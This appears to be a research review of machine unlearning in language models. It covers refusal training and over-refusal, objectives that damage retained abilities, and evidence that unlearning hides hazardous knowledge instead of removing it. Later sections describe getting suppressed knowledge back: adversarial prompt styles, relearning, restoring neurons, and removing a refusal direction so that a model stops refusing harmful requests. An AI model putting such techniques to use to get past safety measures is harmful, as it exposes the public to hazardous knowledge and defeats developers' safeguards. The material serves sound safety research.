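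In their own method, the model writes its training replies with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a safety classifier filters out the unsafe ones. After this training, the smallest model refused only 6.4% of the harmless questions, and its reasoning score fell by one point. The classifier accepts many different replies, but the instruction makes some more likely than others, and the comparison changes both where the text comes from and how varied it is. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) similarly reports that targets from an outside teacher make multimodal reasoning models drift and refuse harmless requests more often. These results fit the argument about distance, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of accepted replies.

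### Unlearning and refusals in vision-language models

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, compared NPO and RMU with supervised refusal training on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. In the safety dataset VLGuard, over 80% of the harmless questions began with "what", and only harmful ones began with "share", so a model trained to refuse the harmful questions could learn to rely on these words. To test this, the researchers reworded harmful questions to begin with "What", allowing three attempts each, and reworded harmless ones to begin with "Share".

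| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful requests that succeed (%) | After rewording (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | After rewording (%) | Average of four image-question tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 64.1 |
| Refusal training | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 | 64.3 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 63.3 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 62.9 |

The unlearned models refused far fewer harmless requests, but the refusal-trained model did slightly better on ordinary image questions. Low over-refusal therefore doesn't by itself show that a method has changed the model less overall. The rejection rate also counts only refusals, so an irrelevant reply to a harmless question wouldn't raise it. On harmful questions that hadn't been reworded, 94% of the RMU model's replies and 46% of the NPO model's were irrelevant, whereas the refusal-trained model refused almost every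 time.

The width of the safe region doesn't easily explain RMU's lead over NPO, since RMU trains toward a single point in the model's internal activations, while NPO has no target. A likelier reason for the low over-refusal is that neither method trains the model to associate the first word of a question with refusal. Using the same opening words in the questions to refuse and the questions to answer might fix much of the problem while keeping the written targets. *Safety Mirage* compares methods that differ in several ways and doesn't measure the shift in output probabilities, so it can't isolate the effect of the region's width.

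### A band instead of a point

Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, proposes an objective with an explicit region where forgetting can stop. Let $s_i$ be the model's average loss per token on forget-set text $i$. Before training, the program measures the original model's loss on similar texts that it has not seen, and uses these values to set a band from $a_i$ to $b_i$. For news articles, the band runs from the median to the 90th percentile. The forget loss is the average over the texts of

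$$h(a_i - s_i) + \gamma\, h(s_i - b_i), \qquad h(u) = \tau \log\left(1 + e^{u/\tau}\right)$$

The function $h$ is close to zero when $u$ is well below zero and close to $u$ when it is well above. When the text's loss is below the band, the training objective therefore raises it almost as strongly as gradient ascent does. When the text's loss is above the band, the $\gamma$ term brings it back down. Yao set $\tau$ to 0.25 and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

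With these values, the band isn't completely flat. In Yao's illustration, a memorised answer starts with a loss of 0.4 and the band runs from 1.4 to 2.2. The two terms balance at a loss of about 1.9, so training still pushes the loss weakly towards that point.

Yao never varies the width of the band but removes its upper edge in one test, which widens the accepted region. The table gives the average losses on news articles from the MUSE benchmark. Forgetting should raise the forget loss and leave the retain loss low.

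| Version | Training steps | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band with both edges | 40 | 1.530 | 1.598 |
| Band with both edges | 50 | 1.800 | 1.852 |
| Lower edge only | 40 | 1.711 | 1.790 |
| Lower edge only | 50 | 2.107 | 2.171 |

At equal forgetting, the narrower region preserves only slightly more than the wider one. Its retain loss was 0.19 lower at step 40, but that model had also forgotten less. Linear interpolation between the two checkpoints with both edges gives a retain loss of about 1.77 at a forget loss of 1.711, compared with 1.79 with only the lower edge. Yao ran this test with one random seed and 200 examples, and only 12.5% of the forget texts were inside the band at step 40, so it is weak evidence for or against an effect of width.

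In a separate test on TOFU, H2DF with only a lower edge varied much less across three random seeds than gradient ascent did. The standard deviation of the retain loss was 0.047 for H2DF and 0.190 for gradient ascent. But H2DF also trained on retained examples at every tenth step. Gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss and no band was about equally stable (0.051), so the retained examples may account for H2DF's lower variation.

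### An experiment that would settle the question

An experiment could vary only the set of accepted replies, keeping the same model, questions, trainable weights and method of sampling replies during training.

1. **Build nested sets of replies.** Sample many replies to each forget-set question from the original model and have a judge remove those that leak the answer. The smallest set would contain one refusal. Larger sets would add other refusals, then deflections, then every readable reply that doesn't leak, and finally gibberish.
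2. **Train towards each set in the same way.** Reward any reply in the set equally, and draw new samples from the current model throughout. A reward can't reinforce a reply that never appears, and Balbastre and colleagues found that their larger models often learned nothing without a warm-up. If a warm-up is necessary, all versions should share it, and the researchers should measure shift from the model before the warm-up.
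3. **Match the forgetting.** Compare checkpoints at which the same share of sampled replies leaks, for example 1%, on new wordings of the questions. Repeat each run with several random seeds and learning rates.
4. **Measure shift in both places.** Calculate the KL divergence on forget-set questions and compare it with the theoretical minimum for each set. Then calculate it on closely related questions that the model should still answer, and on unrelated ones, alongside accuracy and over-refusal.

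Two more comparisons would separate the effect of width from that of closeness. Researchers could train towards sets that contain equal numbers of replies but have different probabilities under the original model, such as a set of common deflections and a set of rare refusals. They could also add thousands of very unlikely replies to a set, which should make almost no difference if the theorem holds in practice.

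The argument for wide regions would hold if the shift on retained questions fell as the sets grew and depended on how probable the accepted replies originally were. If the shift fell only on forget-set questions, the theorem would be correct but of little use for protecting other abilities. If a single common deflection did as little damage as a much larger set, developers could keep using a predictable written reply, chosen from those the model already tends to give.

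## Which retained capabilities suffer and why

A model that has unlearned one subject may know less about others, refuse harmless requests or reason badly. One explanation is that the training target causes the damage, since a model trained toward refusals will refuse too much. Another is that forgotten and retained texts depend on some of the same parts of the model, so any training on the forget set disturbs both.

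The arithmetic of a single training step has room for both causes. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $a$ into an output vector $Wa$. For each forget-set token $t$, let $a_t$ be its input and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, use the fact that the update to $W$ is a sum of products of these vectors. With step size $\eta$,

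$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t g_t a_t^\top$$

For a token in a retained text, with input $a_r$, the output therefore changes by

$$\Delta W a_r = -\eta \sum_t (a_t \cdot a_r)\, g_t$$

The choice of target affects $g_t$, and so the direction in which the retained output moves. The product $a_t \cdot a_r$ measures how much the two inputs overlap. If it is zero for every forget-set token, this layer's output for the retained token doesn't change, whatever the target. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) similarly uses the chain rule to write gradient ascent, NPO and RMU in one form, where the losses differ only in the vector they pass back to the model's representations. The formula for the change in retained output covers only one step in one layer. Over many steps, the choice of target also affects the overlap, because training changes the inputs to later layers.

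### What the target vector changes

*Beyond Forgetting* keeps the forget set fixed and varies the vector that training adds to its representations. Unlike RMU, it moves each representation $h$ by the same amount from its original value $h^{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\left\|h - (h^{\mathrm{ref}} + c\,w)\right\|^2$$

To find $w$ for a concept such as truthfulness, the program collects true and false answers, trains a linear classifier to tell their representations apart, and scales the classifier's weight vector to length one. The forget set was WMDP's biology and cyber texts, the retain set was Wikipedia, and the control was a random vector.

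| Model and concept | Measure | Original (%) | Random vector (%) | Concept vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, truthfulness | Correct answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, positive sentiment | Negative reviews labelled negative | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal | Harmless instructions refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, country to capital | Capitals named without an instruction | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
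| Qwen2.5-7B, worked examples | Maths problems solved without examples | 10.1 | 6.8 | 47.2 |

The refusal row is the strongest evidence for the first explanation. The two unlearned Llama models had almost the same MMLU score (62.7% with the random vector and 62.5% with the refusal vector) and similar WMDP scores (34.0% and 31.8%). But the random-vector model refused about 5% of harmless instructions, while the refusal-vector model refused all of them. Li and colleagues had found that the vector's direction didn't matter for forgetting, but it clearly affects what else changes in the model.

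The capitals row tests in-context learning, a model's ability to work out a task from its prompt. The prompt gave a country and the word "Label:", without specifying the kind of label. With a clear instruction, the original Zephyr already named 91.5% of the capitals, so the vector served as an instruction and added no knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting*, the vector for antonyms cut the score on capitals from 24.6% to 8.4%, which contradicts the paper's claim that such vectors do not affect unrelated tasks.

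The maths result came with a loss on MMLU, where Qwen's score fell from 71.8% to 58.7%, but only to 69.0% under the random vector. However, the random vector hardly made this model forget anything (its WMDP score fell only from 64.4% to 58.8%), so comparing the two runs isn't a fair way to judge damage.

Training can also remove a concept by using the original representation minus its component along $w$ as the target. After Llama-3 unlearned WMDP this way, with the refusal vector as $w$, it refused 1.9% of harmful requests instead of 98.1%. A developer trying to make the model safer would have removed one of its main safeguards, and neither WMDP nor MMLU scores would have shown the loss.

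A random destination vector can also damage retained capabilities. After one run on Mistral-7B, 93.2% of the model's replies to positive reviews were neither "positive" nor "negative". In another run, the figure for negative reviews was 0.5%. Anyone who uses a random vector should therefore test several.

The vector also has to stay the same throughout training. If the program draws a new one uniformly from all directions at every step, the draws average to zero, and the original representation has the lowest average loss. In the experiment, redrawing the vector left the WMDP score at 53.1%, compared with 26.5% for a fixed vector. The cosine similarity between the new and original representations with redrawing was 0.98.

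However, the choice of vector made little difference to the loss of general knowledge. On Zephyr, MMLU fell by 2.5 points with the random vector and 3.5 with the truthfulness vector, and on Mistral by 6.0 and 6.6. The target vector explains why a model starts refusing or classifies every review as positive, but it doesn't explain most of the MMLU loss.

### One pathway for every use of a token

A model computes the score of token $k$ as the dot product of its last representation $h$ and a fixed vector $u_k$, the token's row in the output matrix. In *Break the Output Geometry for Large Language Model Unlearning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Kim, Shen and colleagues report that how this score builds up across layers depends more on the token than on the question. In the Brennermark example, the layers that raise the score of "Trieste" would be much the same whether the user asks for the novelist's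 birthplace or for an Italian port on the Adriatic. Weakening those layers' contribution to lower the score for one question also lowers it for the other.

Kim and colleagues also observe that representations producing the same token differ only in directions perpendicular to $u_k$. They call this set the same-output plane. Part of this is simple algebra, since two representations with equal scores satisfy $u_k \cdot (h_1 - h_2) = 0$. Their method, BOG, preserves the plane for retained contexts and moves the forgotten input off it along $u_k$ alone, by a margin based on the model's statistics for other tokens. They report a better balance of forgetting and utility on TOFU. Their account predicts that a model trained not to say certain words will lose them even in contexts where they are harmless, and an average utility score would mostly hide this damage.

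Dangerous knowledge also shares vocabulary with harmless knowledge. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 harmful requests in six scientific fields, drawn from substances and concepts that regulations list as hazardous. It replaces common names with technical ones, so TNT may appear as "2-methyl-1,3,5-trinitrobenzene" or as a molecular formula. A model interprets such a name with the same rules it uses for medicines and solvents. If unlearning damages the model's grasp of those rules, it may fail on much of ordinary chemistry as well as on the harmful request. Measuring that damage would require harmless requests with equally technical wording, which the benchmark does not include.

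Figures in *TULIP* suggest that the subject of the forget set strongly affects how much general knowledge a model loses. Gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered Zephyr-7B's scores on WMDP's cyber and biology questions by 15 points each, but its MMLU score fell 2.9 points after forgetting cyber and 10.7 after forgetting biology. Across all six methods compared, MMLU losses were 0.3 to 2.9 points for cyber and 6.1 to 10.7 for biology. A likely reason is that MMLU has several subjects on biology and medicine and far fewer on hacking. The forget texts also differ in length and style. The choice of target can't explain the gap, because each method used the same objective for both subjects.

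### Updating only what the forget set does not share

Sondej and colleagues try to remove the shared part from the update. They first found the directions in which the inputs to Llama-3.1-8B's layers vary most on WMDP's biology texts. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on harmless texts. Translated into words, the directions with the most variation corresponded to "virus", "RNA", "the" and "in", while those with little variation corresponded to particular laboratory techniques and virus strains.

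They then measured where several methods change the weights. Four existing methods, including NPO and RMU, put 33–41% of their change within the analysed directions into the top 50. RMU has a fixed target and NPO has none, yet both put a large share of their change into the same shared directions. An attacker who retrains the model on similar texts puts 34% of the change there too, which would explain why such training undoes the unlearning so easily.

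Their method, RepSelect, works as follows:

1. The program trains a small LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour openly. It discards the adapter after unlearning.
2. It runs through the forget set once and adds up the gradient of a gradient ascent loss for each weight matrix in the layers' small neural networks.
3. It splits each summed gradient into perpendicular components with a standard technique, singular value decomposition. Component $i$ has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction and a strength $\lambda_i$.
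4. It weakens the 512 strongest components. For the inputs, with $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest of these strengths, the rule is
$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$
It treats the output side in the same way.
5. It changes the weights once, using the filtered gradient.

The filter weakens the shared directions but does not remove them. Applying it to both sides multiplies component $i$ by $(\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i)^2$, so its strength becomes $\lambda_{\min}^2/\lambda_i$. A component that was ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 ends up a tenth as strong as that weakest component.

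Sondej and colleagues compared methods at equal damage by stopping each one when the model's KL divergence from the original on Wikipedia text exceeded 0.01 nats. With RepSelect, MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original. They then retrained every model for ten epochs on related harmful examples and measured the probability of the unwanted answers. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect's remaining reduction in that probability was 4 to 40 times larger than that of the best of five older methods. On WMDP's biology questions, the average per-token probability of the unwanted answers for Llama rose only from 0.017 to 0.033 during retraining.

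The ratio can be large even when the effect is small, because the older methods achieved so little within the limit. On replies encouraging animal abuse, the remaining drop in probability was about 13% per token. That still cuts the probability of one particular 50-token reply to about a thousandth of its original value, but a model can word a harmful reply in many ways. Also, the limit applies to general text, so a method could stay within it and still make the model lose much of its knowledge of harmless biology that resembles the forget set.

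The most useful test of what causes the damage is the version without step 4, the removal of shared directions. This version used the same loss on the same texts but failed to unlearn within the damage limit, so removing those directions mattered even though the target stayed the same.

One reported figure fits the theory poorly. The ratio of variation on forget texts to variation on retained texts was about 4 in the strongest directions and 1.3 to 1.4 in the weakest, so the strong directions are relatively more characteristic of the forget set. Changing them does damage because retained texts also vary greatly along them. This suggests choosing directions by their importance to retained texts, as Sondej and colleagues now recommend. If $g$ is the forget gradient and $\Sigma$ describes how much each direction varies on retained data, the update $d$ that lowers the forget loss most for a given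 disturbance $d^\top \Sigma d$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1} g$. This amounts to dividing the component of $g$ in each direction by the retain set's variance in that direction. This version did better than the original in their follow-up tests.

The same reasoning applies to a whole update. For a small weight change $\delta$, the retain loss changes by about $\nabla L_r \cdot \delta$, which is zero if $\delta$ is perpendicular to the retain gradient $\nabla L_r$. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (2025) adds a geometric module to existing objectives.

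### Choosing the layer for each input

*TULIP* located the shared part by layer. It copied a single representation from a model trained on TOFU's forgotten authors into the same layer of a model that had not been trained on them, which then finished the computation. Given the earlier answer tokens, the second model predicted 61% of the next tokens correctly without the copied vector and all of them with it. Success in the last layers is nearly guaranteed because little computation remains, but for many tokens the copy already worked in an earlier layer, and that layer varied widely between inputs.

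The paper concludes that a model first forms its answer and then outputs it through layers that it uses for every question. Unlearning should therefore change only the layers up to the point where the answer has formed. To estimate that point, the program multiplies each layer's representation by the output matrix and finds the earliest layer from which the answer token remains the top-ranked token. The forget loss at that layer is the squared cosine between the representation and the answer's output vector, and a retain loss covers all layers.

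Another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B with 10 authors to forget, kept each existing objective and changed only where it was applied. Utility here is the average word overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers on retained questions.

| Objective | Utility, usual layer | Utility, layer chosen per input | Forget quality, usual layer | Forget quality, layer chosen per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
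| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |

When training left the later layers unchanged, utility under the three output-level methods returned to the retrained model's 0.943, so nearly all their damage had come through those layers. RMU already worked at a middle layer and had no damage to repair. These results come from single runs, and word overlap misses some kinds of harm. In a separate test, *TULIP*'s own loss kept utility stable at almost any fixed layer, so choosing the layer for each input may matter more for forgetting than for protecting other abilities. In the WMDP biology test, the model still lost six points on MMLU with this method. A whole science is harder to separate from the rest of a model than facts about invented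 authors are.

### What code models keep

Software libraries often replace old functions with new ones, and a model trained on old code keeps suggesting the old ones. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on this problem, using three small code models and eight Python libraries. They kept a test case only if the original model produced the outdated function in at least one of five attempts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion weights. "Related code" is the share of similar but unaffected examples where the model still called the same function, and HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

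| Method | Outdated function used (%) | Recommended function used (%) | Other functions kept (%) | Related code unchanged (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5 | 19.6 | – | – | 51.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1 | 3.9 | 21.1 | 53.4 | 42.7 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 5.4 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 95.2 | 51.2 |
| NPO | 13.1 | 27.4 | 36.0 | 91.6 | 53.1 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 10.7 | 27.6 | 36.3 | 92.5 | 47.0 |
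| Random replacement code | 0.03 | 0.07 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| Fixed replacement (AdaLoRA-L) | 0.8 | 88.0 | 5.1 | 43.0 | 4.3 |

"Other functions kept" is the share of alternatives in the original model's five samples that reappeared in five new samples. Sampling is random, so even an unchanged model would score below 100%. Liu and colleagues don't report that score, so 36% may be close to the maximum.

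NPO and DPO forgot similar amounts, so comparing them gives a rough test of the effect of adding a written target. Both preserved related code about equally well, but all three models solved 6 to 10 fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems after DPO than after NPO. This loss is small compared with the heavy over-refusal that "I don't know" training causes on TOFU, possibly because a program cut off mid-line looks nothing like a question, so the refusal is less likely to spread.

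AdaLoRA-L, a method for editing facts in a model, trains the model to use the recommended function every time. The edited model did so in most cases but lost nearly all its other abilities, including general programming. Training on random replacement code did similar damage, so choosing a sensible target doesn't guarantee that other abilities survive. DPO also uses a fixed target but did less damage, so a fixed target alone doesn't explain the loss.

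Liu and colleagues rank gradient ascent with retain data first. Their retain set was unusual because it contained the model's own most frequent acceptable completion of each forget-set prompt. The method therefore trained the model to replace the outdated function with code it already tended to produce. Its success is better evidence for training on familiar written targets than for gradient ascent.

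### The retain set as a cause

A retain set protects capabilities that resemble its data, as reasoning models show most clearly. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, found that NPO reduced a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's scores to zero on three difficult maths and science tests, while RMU lowered its average from 65.7% to 48.9%. The loss of reasoning in safety training came from written refusals, but NPO and RMU damaged reasoning without using any written target.

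RMU also left hazardous information in the model's reasoning. On an 8-billion-parameter model, 19.7% of the reasoning chains still revealed something relevant to a WMDP question. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model write reasoning about pieces of the forget texts and pushed the representations of that reasoning toward RMU's random vector as well. Their full method, R²MU, also adds chains of mathematical reasoning to the retain set and trains the model to preserve their representations.

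| 8-billion-weight model | Reasoning chains that leak (%) | Average reasoning score (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.5 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| RMU | 19.7 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| Reasoning also sent to the random vector | 1.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| The same, with maths reasoning in the retain set | 1.0 | 52.6 | 46.4 |

The last two rows have the same random destination and the same forget set, but only one of the models was also trained on maths examples. That model reasons as well as the original, while the other can't solve a single problem. This is probably because reasoning about viruses and reasoning about algebra share many phrases and steps ("wait", "so I need to"), and without maths examples the training didn't separate the form of reasoning from its subject. MMLU stayed about seven points below the original in both models, because maths reasoning does little to protect factual knowledge.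 The maths examples also restored science ability, with the model scoring 40.4% on a graduate-level science test, against 38.9% before unlearning and 36.0% after RMU.

Nobody can list everything a model should keep, so collecting more retain data can't fully prevent the damage that missing data may cause. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the forget texts themselves to protect the rest of the model's capabilities. It assumes that in a memorised sentence, names, dates and other specific facts are less predictable than the grammar around them.

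1. The original model computes the probability of every token in a forget text, and the program marks those with the lowest probabilities. It skips the first few tokens, which are hard to predict only because they have little context.
2. At marked positions, the program deletes the memorised token from the model's output distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities. It can also delete the likeliest alternatives, so that paraphrases disappear too.
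3. At all other positions, it keeps the original distribution.
4. The model trains to match these distributions by minimising the KL divergence.

On TOFU, SHRED lowered the average probability of the forgotten answers to 0.055 and had a utility of 0.637, compared with 0.294 and 0.557 for NPO with a retain set. On MUSE's news articles, SHRED reproduced about as much forgotten text as a retrained model, but it scored only 0.389 on retained knowledge, compared with 0.550 for the retrained model. Hu and colleagues conclude that SHRED outperforms methods that need a retain set, but this is too strong for RWKU, where an entropy-based method with a retain set both forgot and kept slightly more.

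SHRED has no separate retain set, but the unmarked tokens serve the same purpose. They protect grammar and common phrases, which appear in every text, but not other facts about the news. SHRED's results fit this pattern fairly well.

*Exclusive Unlearning* makes the model forget everything outside a chosen domain. The developer therefore has to list every intended use instead of every danger. The method is designed to remove even harmless abilities that nobody thought of, which most other methods preserve, at least when those abilities are far enough from the forget set. This could suit a model with one narrow job but would be a poor choice for a general assistant.

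### Varying the target and the shared directions together

*Beyond Forgetting* compares different targets without filtering the update. Sondej and colleagues filter the update but use only one loss. An experiment that varied the target and also filtered the update could separate the two explanations.

The experiment would use one model, WMDP's biology texts and one retain set, with five objectives: NPO, a random vector, a truthfulness vector, a refusal vector and written refusals. Researchers would train the model with each objective twice, once normally and once after damping the directions that matter most to retained texts. They would stop all ten runs at the same leak rate and repeat the random-vector runs with several different vectors. Before training, they would measure how much the inputs for each test, such as one MMLU subject or a set of harmless instructions, overlap with the inputs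 in the forget set.

If the target is the main cause, the five objectives would damage different abilities, and damping would change little. If shared content is the main cause, every objective would lower scores most on the tests with the most overlap, and damping would limit the drop.

The formula for a single step predicts that the target determines the kind of change and the overlap determines its size. Over-refusal would be the best test because it depends strongly on the target. If the refusal vector again made Llama-3 refuse every harmless instruction, and damping brought the rate back to about 4% with the same vector and the same forgetting, then even over-refusal would need shared directions to spread. Developers could then choose a target for the behaviour they want on forgotten questions, with less concern about its effects on retained capabilities.

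## Whether the content is removed or hidden

Many researchers suspect that unlearning mostly hides content, whatever target the training uses. Yoon and colleagues collect the evidence for this view. Answers that a model had supposedly forgotten can return after paraphrased prompts, jailbreaks, a little further training, or storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) also argues that apparent forgetting often masks suppression or refusal. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) argues that preference training such as DPO also deactivates unwanted abilities without removing them.

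Unlearning may hide content rather than remove it because the losses measure a model's outputs, or its representations at a chosen layer, and not whether the weights still hold a fact. A small change that blocks an answer can lower the loss as much as undoing all the changes through which the model learned the fact. NPO's gradient shrinks once the answer is improbable enough, so whatever is left of the fact stays in the weights. RepSelect filters its update partly for this reason.

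### Inside models that seem to have forgotten

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the most detailed study of how models hide content. Shone and Dunlap took public checkpoints (saved copies of models) that had been trained to unlearn WMDP's cybersecurity material, and compared the neurons in each with those of the original model. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

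A neuron here is one unit of the small neural network inside a layer. It reads a token's representation $h$, computes a single number called its activation, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the representation. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ its fixed vector, the layer's network produces

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

Because $w_i$ is the same for every input, researchers can work out which words a neuron makes more likely and then see how unlearning changed the neuron's activity.

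The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the study's figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers tested 23 checkpoints on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in two formats. Some checkpoints scored close to chance in the usual format, where the model picks a letter. But when the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

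Wording may explain the rank of some of those right answers. The correct option is sometimes the most natural continuation of the question, and choosing questions that the original model got right makes such cases more common. Testing a model that had never read anything about cybersecurity would show how large this effect is.

But the count of 14 models that hide knowledge may also be too low. With two other unlearning methods, CUT and K-FADE (which is unrelated to the FADE score for comparing models' replies), the right answer ranked first only 32% to 47% of the time, so these models seemed to have forgotten more than most. Cybersecurity questions shifted the models' internal representations in one common direction. When the researchers removed only that direction, the right answer ranked first 72% to 84% of the time. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different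 questions, so most of the answers must still have been in the weights.

### Two ways of hiding an answer

新智元 describes two mechanisms. In the first, text about cybersecurity works like a trigger. When it appears in the input, something disturbs the computation in later layers, and the model can no longer use its knowledge. Shone and Dunlap call this "backdoor"-like, after hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue. The checkpoints that look most successful on the usual multiple-choice test work this way.

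In the second case, the model still computes the answer, but training makes it suppress that answer just before the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR all have this effect. TAR simulates an attacker's retraining during training so that the model will resist it. In these models, the right answer seems to become the top candidate partway through the layers and then lose that position near the end. Some neurons that were already active on all text became 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active under TAR.

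A few neurons can have a large effect there because little computation remains to correct them. Suppose training multiplies neuron $i$'s activation by $m$. If no later layer responds to the change, the score of token $k$ moves by about

$$(m-1)\, a_i\, (w_i \cdot u_k)$$

where $u_k$ is the token's output vector. With an activation of 0.5, a product $w_i \cdot u_k$ of $-0.4$ and $m = 20$, the score falls by 3.8, which makes the token about 45 times less likely relative to the others if their scores stay the same. A neuron that is active on all text is always available for this purpose. It also affects questions on every other subject, which may be one reason why gradient ascent and NPO do so much general damage without retain data.

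The mechanism seems to depend more on where the loss acts than on whether it has a target. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO have no target and calculate their losses from output probabilities, so a change near the output is enough to meet their objectives. RMU trains a model to replace its representation of hazardous text with a random vector at an early or middle layer, which closely matches the trigger mechanism. Pan and Wang's RMU model fits this mechanism too, since its MMLU score dropped to chance after a conversation about the forgotten biology. Circuit breakers have no target but act on internal representations, so they probably resemble RMU more than NPO. Refusal training has a target and acts on the output, so it more likely causes late suppression, but none of the four methods that 新智元 lists for late suppression is trained on refusals.

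The researchers could also reverse some of the unlearning by restoring neurons to their earlier behaviour. In several checkpoints, restoring only a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

In the study's companion piece, also covered by 新智元, removing a fact took more neurons than restoring answers did. For 15 of 18 facts, the researchers had to disable between 44 and 273 neurons per fact. When they did this for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. That is a sensible guess given what it still knew about Latin American writers, and it resembles what a model retrained without the data would invent. If a few dozen neurons can restore several answers at once, unlearning probably never removed each fact separately.

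### Adversarial questions on TOFU

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested what someone who can only type questions, and so can't restore neurons, might still get from an unlearned model. The researchers are from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Microsoft Research publicised the work in November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's invented authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods change only the prompt, not the weights. Their forget quality fell almost to zero when the forget set grew to 20 authors, so they were left out of the adversarial test. For the other four, a second language model wrote prompts about two forgotten authors in eight styles, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, and revised those that failed. A third model judged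 how much of the recorded answer each reply revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attempt with a score above 0.2 counted as a success.

| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Successful attempts, all styles (%) | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Direct questions (%) | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice (%) | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
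| Completing a partial text (%) | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |

Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO) trains the model on other plausible answers. The model without any unlearning revealed the content 87.5% of the time, so the four methods achieved little by this measure, although SimNPO was almost indistinguishable from a retrained model on the standard test.

The figures probably overstate how much of the content the models retain. A threshold of 0.2 is low, and the judge's scores closely followed word overlap with the recorded answers (correlation 0.92). A retrained model's replies also overlap with those answers, so it might pass the threshold on many questions about authors it was never trained on. Gupta and colleagues compare their results with the original model's rate, not a retrained model's.

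Their main example has the same problem. SimNPO's model gave Kuwait City as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, which anyone could guess from his name.

A person who didn't know the judge's verdicts checked ten replies and disagreed with the judge on three. In two, the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak, and in the third it had missed a real leak. The test also covers only 40 questions. It is good evidence that a high forget quality doesn't guarantee safe replies, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many facts survived.

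Translated questions produced far fewer leaks. In seven other languages, 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) passed a threshold for word overlap. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the models replied in those languages and the recorded answers were in English, word overlap would miss most correct answers, so the zeros may be due more to the measure than to the models.

### Relearning

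Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous abilities that unlearning was supposed to have removed, and found that jailbreaks could work on unlearned models despite earlier reports that they didn't. A research note by duahaulaplanh reports that Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from the representations of a model unlearned with RMU and recovered about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions, and about 45% on cybersecurity. For a model that had dropped from 63.7% to 31.2% on biology, as Zephyr-7B did in Li and colleagues' experiments, that would mean a return to about 54%.

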